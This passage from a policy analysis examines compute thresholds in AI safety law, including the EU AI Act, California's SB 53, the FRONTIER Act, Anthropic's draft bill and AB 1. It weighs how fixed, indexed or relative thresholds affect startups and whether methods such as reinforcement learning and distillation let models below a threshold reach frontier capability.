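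Ball gives examples from both large and small developers. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, released an open model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one eighteenth of the parameters, based on unofficial estimates of GPT-4's size. The Japanese company Sakana AI merged existing open models into one that scored better than any of its components, which took very little compute because nobody had to train a model from scratch. Google DeepMind developed a way to spread training across several sites. Ball suggests that universities could use it to pool their computers, although that would help small groups reach a threshold rather than avoid one.

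The equation from Ho and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much capability a developer would lose by staying under a threshold. Suppose a startup plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP but cuts the run to just under 10^26 to stay outside the American laws. It would lose about 0.12 units of capability, or roughly a ninth of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. At the average rate of improvement in methods, it could make up the loss in about five months, a minor delay for a developer that doesn't need to be among the leaders.

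This supports Ball's claim that a threshold rewards avoidance, but it also weakens the claim that thresholds will burden startups, because a startup that can stay below the threshold this easily can also avoid the duties. Avoiding them is hardest for developers that compete directly with the leaders, for whom five months is a long time. The leaders themselves have usually put their efficiency savings into bigger training runs instead of training with less compute.

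Ball argues that if governments keep raising the threshold to match the frontier, it will cover only the largest companies. The rule will then do little for safety, because those companies, in Ball's view, already test their models seriously, and smaller developers will soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If governments leave the threshold at about 10^26, much of the industry will eventually fall under government oversight. Ball considers that a very heavy burden when advanced AI has caused so little visible harm.

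Both parts of this argument rely on facts from 2024 that have since changed. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) points to a summer of "rogue AI incidents" and to AI company employees warning of disaster. Such incidents make it harder to argue that outside checks on the largest companies would add little. The second future also depends on how heavy the oversight is. Ball accepted that governments could keep reporting requirements for frontier models, and the duties that California, New York and Illinois place on small frontier developers are mostly reporting requirements. For everything else, he preferred changes to existing law, voluntary technical standards and better guidance on testing. In a paper he later co-wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Ball proposed that rules should depend on features of the company, such as its yearly spending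 on AI research.

### Anthropic's draft bill

David Sacks, a venture investor, brought the startups' objection to national attention while advising the White House on AI. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to its own advantage. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", The Decoder reported.

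According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would require outside evaluators to check developers' models. It would also let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model that posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law treats as catastrophic.

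Sacks, who had left the administration by then, responded the next day on X with a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He wrote that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". But he argued that the draft as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

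Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He argued that rules meant for advanced systems would therefore reach developers of much less capable ones, and that well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small firms and independent developers.

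GPT-4 probably passed 10^25 operations of training compute in 2023, and that level no longer marks the frontier. If computing prices fall by 30% a year, a law that covered every developer above that level would in five years apply to any startup that had raised a modest funding round and spent it on training a model.

Both sides have money at stake. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, although he and the firm said they had sold large parts of their AI holdings, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic would gain if regulation slowed its smaller competitors.

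Amodei had already answered the general accusation in August 2026, when he wrote on X that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller competitors, according to Fortune (2026). He added that many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or spending.

Anthropic's reply to the leak dealt mainly with the opposite complaint, from safety advocates who thought the draft too weak. They objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would find it too hard to block a dangerous model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. If he is right, one of the draft's main duties would be fairly cheap for any startup it covered. Anthropic promised to rewrite the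 section on which state laws the bill would override.

### Which startups Anthropic's criteria could reach

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the draft as "a translation of those ideas into legislative language", meaning the ideas in a policy framework that the company published in June 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces the statement. The framework, from Anthropic (2026), sets two conditions for a "Covered Developer", and a developer must meet both:

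- It develops AI models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year in AI-derived revenue, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduces the framework, repeats that the rules should apply "only" to developers that meet both conditions. Cimino said the draft leaves out some of what Anthropic wants in law, so the framework is a guide to the draft's coverage but may not match it exactly. The 24/7 Wall St. and EconoTimes reports of Sacks's remarks don't mention a company-size test.

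If the bill keeps both its compute threshold and its financial condition, most startups will not be covered, however cheap compute becomes. A company would also need half a billion dollars in AI revenue or a billion-dollar research budget, so one with $40 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending could train a model with a hundred times the threshold amount of compute without being covered. The bill would cover "most of Silicon Valley" only if most companies there met the financial condition.

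Some startups could still qualify, starting with new labs that have raised billions of dollars before selling anything. A lab that spends $1.2 billion a year on research meets the second condition even with no revenue, and at October's prices it could pay for a training run of 10^25 FLOP with less than 2% of that budget. These labs could be covered as soon as such a bill took effect. The framework is stricter in this respect than the other American measures, because a lab without revenue cannot be a "large" developer under the state laws or the FRONTIER Act, however much it spends.

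A second group of companies would qualify as their revenue grew. A startup with $50 million in AI revenue that doubles its sales every year will pass $500 million in a little over three years. If it sells products built on other companies' models, it might train its own model to save money, and a low compute threshold could then cover it. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs $19 million, or about 4% of $500 million in revenue, while a run of 10^26 FLOP costs 38%. Many companies of that size could afford the smaller run, but few could afford the larger one.

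The same applies to established software companies, for which Sacks's warning is most plausible. The framework does not define "AI-derived revenue". If a company had to count all sales of any product with AI features, many ordinary software firms could pass $500 million within a few years. Once a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs $3 million, the compute condition would exclude hardly any of those firms that wanted to train a general model. These firms are not startups, but they are also not among the handful of frontier companies that legislators have in mind.

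Officials or legislators could also change the criteria. Anthropic's framework calls for a government agency to review them at least once a year. Anthropic has already changed its own proposed revenue cutoff, which was around $100 million in July 2025, according to PPC Land, a fifth of the present one. But Hashim describes the leaked draft as "remarkably rigid" because it gives Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If the draft also omits the yearly review of coverage, only Congress could raise the 10^25 threshold.

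In the table's example, a startup trains a model in 2031 with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for about $48 million. The startup earns $40 million a year, spends $200 million a year on AI research, and offers its model in all these places. The example assumes that today's figures still apply in 2031.

| Measure | Is the startup covered? | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed and vetoed | No | Training cost below $100 million |
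| California, New York and Illinois laws | Yes, with the lighter duties | More than 10^26 operations; revenue below $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, in the bottom tier | More than 10^26 operations; revenue below $50 million |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with the full systemic-risk duties unless it rebuts the presumption | More than 10^25 FLOP; no company-size test |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | No | Revenue and research spending both too low |

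Sacks's warning therefore fits the EU AI Act, which already applies, much better than it fits Anthropic's framework.

A law could also hurt small developers that it does not cover. Midha points out that startups build on models that companies such as Meta and Mistral release openly, which saves them the cost of the original training. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could in extreme cases require a large developer to restrict access to a model already in use. A developer can restrict a closed model by changing its own service, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded. A large company that feared such an order might stop publishing its most capable models, and startups that relied on them would have to pay for access to closed models or train their own.

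## The case for keeping a compute threshold and raising it over time

Many researchers who favour compute thresholds accept that a fixed one will eventually reach small developers. They would raise the threshold instead of abolishing it, because a safety law without one would require testing or supervising far more developers. Lawmakers have partly adopted this view. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill all provide for reviews of their thresholds, but they differ in who decides, how long a change takes and whether the threshold can move down as well as up.

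### The threshold as a first filter

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he questioned whether a law should count training operations rather than assess a model's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article written soon after the veto, argues that assessing those risks means testing for dangerous capabilities, which is slow and expensive. Without a threshold, every developer would have to test every new model, which the article calls "a death knell for many startups". A threshold limits the testing to developers of the largest models, and the results determine whether any restrictions follow.

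Heim and Koessler base their case for a filter on the principle that cruder measures should trigger duties that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. In their view, crossing the threshold should therefore trigger only notification, testing and a few precautions, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft. A developer could drop these precautions if its model turned out to be harmless.

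Regulators in other fields already use thresholds to decide when closer scrutiny is needed. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they average 45 million monthly users in the Union.

Existing AI laws follow this approach only in part. The EU AI Act comes closest, since a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler also want the EU's codes of practice, which spell out the Act's duties, to adjust the required precautions to the test results. In California, New York and Illinois, revenue determines whether a frontier developer has the heavier duties, and reassuring test results don't remove any of them. However, small frontier developers in those states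 mainly have to file reports, and a crude filter can reasonably trigger that kind of duty.

A compute threshold protects small developers because compute roughly tracks cost. Suppose again that compliance costs $2 million a year. At October's rental prices, that is about 1% of the $190 million bill for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If the price of an operation falls by 30% a year, the same run will cost about $32 million in five years, and compliance will equal 6% of the bill. If the threshold rose as prices fell, the share would stay at 1% for a run at the threshold. The training bill is only a rough guide to what a developer can afford, though, because a startup may have spent most of its funding on the run and have little left for lawyers and testers.

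### Who can change the thresholds

The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a measure that amends details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. Heim and Koessler point out that algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it.

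The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission must consult experts from the member states before adopting the act, then send it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block the act within three months, and either can extend this period by three more. An act adopted in January 2027 could therefore take effect in April, in July if the period is extended, or sooner if both institutions say they will not object. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024. The power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal, and either can revoke it at any time.

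In July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed the Commission to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision. In October, the Commission's research service published an outside study by four researchers, including Heim, that recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*). They argued that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the regulator should focus on only as many as it can evaluate properly.

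The Commission then listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on a press report of an internal note. As of April, it had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The official text of the Act still set the threshold at 10^25 as of 27 July 2026.

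Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would make a large difference to open-weight developers. The computing needed to train a model at the threshold would cost about $190 million at October's prices, instead of $19 million. Llama 3.1 405B, at roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, and a similar model from a smaller lab would keep the exemption from documentation duties that the Act gives free and open-source models.

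California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, which SB 53 added. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, presents this review as the law's way of addressing the risk that more and more developers will cross the threshold. But only the Legislature can adopt a change, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Earlier drafts would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with the yearly recommendations, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly.

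The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. California's official register of agency reports showed none filed by August 2026 under its entry for them, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. If a bill based on them followed SB 53's timetable, with a signature in September and effect from the following January, a new threshold would apply from January 2028. It would not by itself change the laws of New York and Illinois, which copied California's figure.

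Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute threshold by regulation, as well as the revenue and spending figures that define the upper tiers, but could not lower any of them. The Under Secretary would have to review these figures at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising them or leaving them unchanged. An increase would require public consultation and could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule was published.

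The bill requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that include the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If better methods made models below 10^26 operations dangerous, following that instruction would require a lower threshold, which only Congress could set. The waiting period is also oddly designed, because the power can only remove duties. Notice helps a developer that is about to become subject to a law, but here it would keep a small developer under the law for six months after the government had decided to exempt it. The power is still a proposal, and the latest action LegiScan records on the bill is its referral to committee on 23 July 2026.

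Two years is also a long time between reviews. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, it would grow 16- to 25-fold in two years. They recommend reviews twice a year, while Heim and Koessler suggested checking the thresholds in President Biden's executive order at least every couple of months.

### Thresholds that follow the largest training run

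A relative threshold would rise without anyone's decision. Heim and Koessler describe one version, which Erben and colleagues also put forward as an option for the EU:

threshold = largest known training run ÷ 10

If the largest known run used 10^27 FLOP, the law would apply to models trained with more than 10^26. If someone then trained a model with 4 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 4 × 10^26. As long as the leaders kept increasing their training compute, developers far behind them would remain exempt even if computing became much cheaper. This fits Erben and colleagues' recommendation that thresholds pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

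The drawback is that a developer's legal status depends on what its largest competitor has done, which the competitor may keep secret. Suppose the largest known run is 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that, 3 × 10^25. In January, a small lab plans a model with 5 × 10^25, which costs about $95 million at October's prices, and starts preparing for the law's duties. In February, a rival finishes a run of 10^27 without telling anyone. If the regulator had known, the threshold would have risen to 10^26, twice what the lab is using. When the rival publishes the figure in September, the lab learns it has spent months complying with rules meant for models at least twice as large as its own.

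A mistaken estimate could do more harm. Suppose the regulator first sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, based on an outside estimate that the rival used 10^27. The lab spends its $95 million believing it is exempt. The rival then proves that it used only 3 × 10^26, so the threshold falls to 3 × 10^25 and the law covers the lab after all.

A legislature could prevent the second case by never letting the threshold fall, or by applying the threshold in force when training began. The lab would then know its worst case in advance, because a new record could only raise the threshold. It still would not know when it would become exempt, or whether a run planned for next year would be covered.

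The rule also gives the leading developer an incentive to report a larger training run, since this would exempt some of its competitors while the developer itself stayed covered. The regulator could require confidential reports, but if the threshold were exactly one tenth of the largest run, publishing it would reveal the confidential figure. Erben and colleagues' alternative is to base the threshold on the overall growth trend of frontier training runs, which they consider more robust. This would also make any single developer's figure less important and harder to work out.

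In its review, California's Department of Technology must consider how well a developer can tell, before training starts, whether the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A threshold set as a fixed number of operations meets both criteria much better than one set as a fraction of another developer's undisclosed training run.

### Schedules, indexes and reviews

A legislature could instead write future thresholds into the law, for example 10^26 operations in 2027, 2 × 10^26 in 2028 and 4 × 10^26 in 2029. This would give developers more notice than any other method, since a startup could see years ahead whether a planned run would cross the threshold. But legislators would have to guess how fast AI will develop. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that the cost of training, the supply of chips and the difficulty of running so many at once could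 slow the growth of training compute. Suppose a schedule raises the threshold fourfold a year, close to the recent growth rate of training compute, and the largest run starts at ten times the threshold. If the largest run only doubles in size each year, the threshold will overtake it in the fourth year, and the law will no longer cover any developer's new runs.

Indexing ties the threshold to a published statistic. The United States has done this for two decades to decide which mergers companies must report to the government in advance. Congress set the basic threshold at $50 million when it amended the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act in 2000, and since 2005 the Federal Trade Commission has adjusted it every year for the change in gross national product. The Commission usually publishes the new figure in January, and it takes effect 30 days later. The threshold rose from $126.4 million in 2025 to $133.9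 million in 2026. It has also fallen after recessions, as in 2010 and 2021.

The merger index needs no yearly political decision, and it relies on an official statistic that merging companies don't control. It also moves slowly enough that a month's notice rarely causes trouble. The merger threshold took about 25 years to grow 2.7-fold. If the price of a computing operation falls by 30% a year, a compute threshold would need to grow that much in less than three years just to keep the cost of crossing it constant.

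A compute threshold would therefore need to be indexed to computing prices. If prices fell 30% a year, the threshold would rise by about 43% a year, from 10^26 to nearly 6 × 10^26 FLOP after five years. The startup in the earlier example, which trains a model in 2031 with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for $48 million, would then be well below the threshold. SB 1047's cost test would have had much the same effect, because $100 million buys more operations as prices fall.

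But chip prices do not always fall. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, and an index based on it would have cut a threshold of 10^26 to about 7.2 × 10^25. Developers would have come under the law because chips had become scarce, which is the opposite of what the index is for. The legislature could allow the index only to raise the threshold, but it would still have to choose between price series that can differ. In mid-October 2026, advertised H100 rental prices were 29% higher than the index of completed rentals.

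The table compares these methods with the reviews that lawmakers have chosen. It starts from a threshold of 10^26 and a largest known run of 10^27.

| Method | Threshold after two years | Notice to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule in the law, doubling each year | 4 × 10^26 | Years |
| Index of computing prices, if they fall 30% a year | About 2 × 10^26 | A few weeks for the exact figure, on the merger model; the likely range earlier |
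| One tenth of the largest known run, if that grows 4.5-fold a year | About 2 × 10^27 | None, unless the regulator fixes the figure in advance |
| Commission's delegated act (EU) | Depends on the decision | Usually three to six months after adoption |
| Regulation under the FRONTIER Act | Depends on the decision; cannot be lower | At least 180 days after the final rule |
| New California law | Depends on the decision | About three months after signature, on SB 53's timetable |

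A review can take account of evidence that no formula includes, such as test results or a serious accident. But developers can't be sure that a review will lead to a change. A company that planned a European release in July 2025 had reason to expect a higher threshold and would still have been waiting for one a year later.

American bank regulation shows how long it can take to raise a fixed threshold. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets, and it did not index that figure. In May 2018, Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion through the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act. The act released companies with less than $100 billion immediately and, 18 months later, those with between $100 billion and $250 billion. Congress took eight years to raise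 the threshold fivefold, while the compute used to train notable models has recently grown about fivefold in a single year.

### Dangerous models below a raised threshold

Heim and Koessler concede that raising a threshold exempts some models that the law used to cover, and that those models may be or become dangerous. Cheaper hardware does not make a model trained with 10^26 FLOP safer, so regulators who raise the threshold only to relieve small developers accept "a higher level of risk for society".

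The added risk depends on how fast the threshold rises. Suppose a legislature raises a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in line with falling computing prices for two years, to about 2 × 10^26, while methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate. A model just below the new threshold would then be about as capable as one trained today with 7.3 × 10^27 FLOP. With an unchanged threshold, the figure would be 3.6 × 10^27. Better methods account for a factor of 36, and the higher threshold for a factor of only two. If the threshold instead rose 4.5-fold a year to match the growth of the leaders' training runs, the increase would account for a factor of about 20. The objection is therefore much stronger against a relative threshold than against one that only offsets cheaper computing.

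Supporters also disagree with critics about what a threshold is for. Erben and colleagues ask which of two purposes regulators have in mind. If regulators want to examine the first models to reach a new level and learn what is coming, the threshold should rise with the frontier. If they want to cover every model with a given ability, it should fall as methods improve. Transformer's article defends only the first purpose, and leaves open how governments should deal with dangerous abilities once they spread to smaller models.

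The article suggests raising the threshold only after developers have tested a generation of models above it and found nothing dangerous. This is safer than an automatic rise, but the tests may miss something. Heim and Koessler stress that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability. They also cite estimates that fine-tuning and other changes after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They suggest that regulators could allow a margin of about a factor of ten, so that reassuring tests of models trained with 10^27 FLOP would justify a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. This margin is especially sensible for open-weight models, because others can keep improving them after release.

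Heim and Koessler give reasons why the risk at a given level of capability might also decline over time. Defenders can use AI too, for instance to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them, and institutions may get better at handling failures. Such progress would justify a higher threshold, but it is uncertain, and attackers may become more numerous or more capable.

In the EU, the Commission can add models below the threshold to the systemic-risk category, so it could still cover models that a higher threshold would miss. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Erben and colleagues argue that the threshold therefore does not need to be perfect. However, the Commission must first find out about the model, and a provider below the threshold has no duty to notify it based on compute alone.

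Congress left a similar safeguard when it raised the bank threshold. The Federal Reserve could still apply the stricter standards to a bank holding company with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets if it judged this necessary for financial stability or the company's soundness. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, so the Federal Reserve had the power to apply stricter rules to a bank of its size. The bank failed in March 2023, and the government invoked an exception for systemic risk to protect all its depositors. In a review published that April, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that its own looser rules after the 2018 act had impeded effective supervision.

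The FRONTIER Act has a weaker safeguard. The Secretary of Commerce could use the emergency power to suspend only frontier models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, and the bill defines those by the same compute threshold that the Under Secretary could raise. If the threshold rose to 10^27 operations, the Secretary could no longer use that power to suspend a model trained with 5 × 10^26. A developer that had trained nothing larger would also no longer have to report safety incidents, so the government might not learn that the model had become dangerous.

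## The case for lowering the threshold

Some legislators want to lower the compute threshold because developers can now train very capable models with fewer than 10^26 operations. On 7 December 2026, California Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would cut the state's threshold tenfold, to 10^25 FLOP. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would also toughen enforcement of SB 53 and place outside evaluators inside AI companies. A lower threshold would cover more of the models that large companies train efficiently, but it could also cover smaller developers, whose models may not be dangerous.

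### Anthropic's disclosure

Three days before the bill appeared, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that AI companies usually keep secret. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with "considerably less" (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

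Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, announced the same thing on X that day. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. SB 53 also counts those stages, so the figure can be compared with California's threshold. McCandlish also referred to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers' models, the number in Anthropic's draft bill.

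Anthropic had given a similar hint in early 2025, when it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note that Willison (2025) published. It added that future models would be much bigger. Many outsiders therefore assumed that the 2026 models were far above 10^26 FLOP, and David Sacks put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP days before Kaplan's article.

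The disclosure covers "most" Claude models, so the largest may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public clues, argued in the LessWrong discussion that Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. He thinks Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too, while several earlier Opus models were probably below the threshold. He also guesses that Anthropic's next large model, whose training it has delayed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27. These estimates are uncertain, and Nesov had to revise an earlier one, 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, after the disclosure.

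If Nesov is right, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53 because of its largest models. But the law requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so a Claude model below 10^26 FLOP would not need one, even if it were among the best in the world when it came out. A company that never trained anything above the threshold would have no duties under the law.

Nesov also asks how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Suppose Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods developed since then cut the compute needed to a third, as he estimates. A developer using those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0. On these assumptions, the American threshold is about right for that level of capability today, but if methods keep improving sixfold a year, it will be about six times too high by the end of 2027.

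### How models improve without more pretraining

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, warned in 2024 that compute thresholds were shortsighted. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises two of her reasons. The first is that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, so a threshold that separates dangerous models from safe ones today may not do so next year. The second is that much of a model's ability can come from how people use it after training, which training compute doesn't measure.

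Evidence since then has mostly supported her on capability. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Later training now relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming exercises, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

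Kaplan's article separates the effects of the two stages. It compares pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks, described in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. A lower loss is better, and so is a higher score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures for four OpenAI models:

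| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of the others but scored 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The scores come from tests run under different settings, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out. A gap of three points may therefore mean little, but the different settings are less likely to explain a gap of 22.

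SB 53 counts the operations used for reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid its compute threshold just by using that method. But reinforcement learning weakens the connection between the count and the model's capability. If an operation used for reinforcement learning adds more capability than one used for pretraining, developers can shift operations to it and get a stronger model from the same total. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Kaplan calls loss a far better measure of capability than total training compute, even though loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. This judgement is awkward for Kaplan's company, whose own policy framework uses a compute threshold, although a poor measure can still be a useful first filter.

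A model can also do better if it uses more computation when it answers. It can reason for longer, or try many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that writes working attack code on 5% of its attempts has about a 92% chance of producing at least one working version in 50 attempts. The attacker can run each version to see whether it works. The extra computation comes from using the model rather than training it, so neither the EU AI Act's threshold nor the one in Biden's executive order counts it.

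Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute to answer. This hundredfold reduction is illustrative rather than measured. Repeated attempts also help much less when nobody can quickly recognise a correct answer. It takes seconds to detect that a piece of software has failed, but someone trying to make a pathogen might need weeks of laboratory work to discover that the instructions were wrong.

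The third source of capability is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on answers from a stronger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained several existing open models on about 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1. One with 32 billion parameters then solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples.

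SB 53's definition of a frontier model does not mention the compute used to train a separate teacher model. A large company could therefore train one model far above 10^26 FLOP and use it to produce a strong student model below the threshold. Nesov speculates that Anthropic did something like this with Opus 4.8, using Mythos 5 as the teacher. If so, Opus 4.8's low compute figure is weak evidence of what a developer without such a teacher could achieve.

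### How far a threshold would have to fall

AB 1's tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress if methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate. At that rate, a developer using today's methods would need about 4 × 10^23 FLOP to match what 10^26 could have achieved in October 2023, when President Biden's order set that threshold. That much compute costs about $740,000 at October's rental prices. If methods improved fourfold a year instead, the developer would need 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and if they improved ninefold, 1.1 × 10^23.

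A threshold at that level would cover many harmless models. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual rule puts its training compute at 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is nearly twice the adjusted threshold, though the model runs on a good laptop and is far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

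Lowering a compute threshold to match the most efficient training methods also brings in developers who use less efficient ones. A university group that follows a published recipe from 2024 might need ten or twenty times as much compute as a leading lab to reach the same capability, so it would cross the threshold with a much weaker model. Covering such a group by mistake would be expensive under AB 1 because of the bill's embedded evaluators.

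Legislators could limit the burden on smaller developers by applying the lower threshold only to large ones, as Anthropic's framework does. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would then cover efficiently trained Claude models but not a startup's model trained with the same amount of compute. Mowshowitz expects AB 1's meaningful restrictions to fall only on frontier labs. But if the bill keeps SB 53's lighter duties for small frontier developers, a startup could become subject to them with a training run that costs $19 million instead of $190 million.

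### Whether small developers can reach dangerous capabilities

Kaplan's disclosure shows that a very large company can train a frontier model with less than 10^26 FLOP, but not that a small company can. Anthropic finds its efficient methods by running many experiments, and the released model's total does not include the compute for those. It also employs some of the field's most experienced researchers and can use its larger models to help train new ones. The disclosure may even mean that small developers are further behind than they seemed, because the leaders' advantage lies partly in methods they do not publish.

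DeepSeek provides better evidence for lowering the threshold. In December 2024 it released V3, an open-weight model that performed about as well as GPT-4o on many tests. OpenAI had released GPT-4o, one of its main models, only months earlier. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek estimated that renting the chips for training would cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek had more resources than a typical startup because it belongs to a hedge fund that had bought thousands of chips, but it was still much smaller than OpenAI.

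The earlier figures on prices and methods allow a rough estimate of how long a smaller developer would take to catch up. Suppose a startup can spend $5 million on its final run, which buys about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP at October's prices, and a leading company has just trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. If methods improve sixfold and operations become 30% cheaper each year, the startup can match that model in about 20 months. If the leading model took only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, as Kaplan's disclosure makes more plausible, the wait falls to about 14 months. The startup would need longer without access to the leader's unpublished methods.

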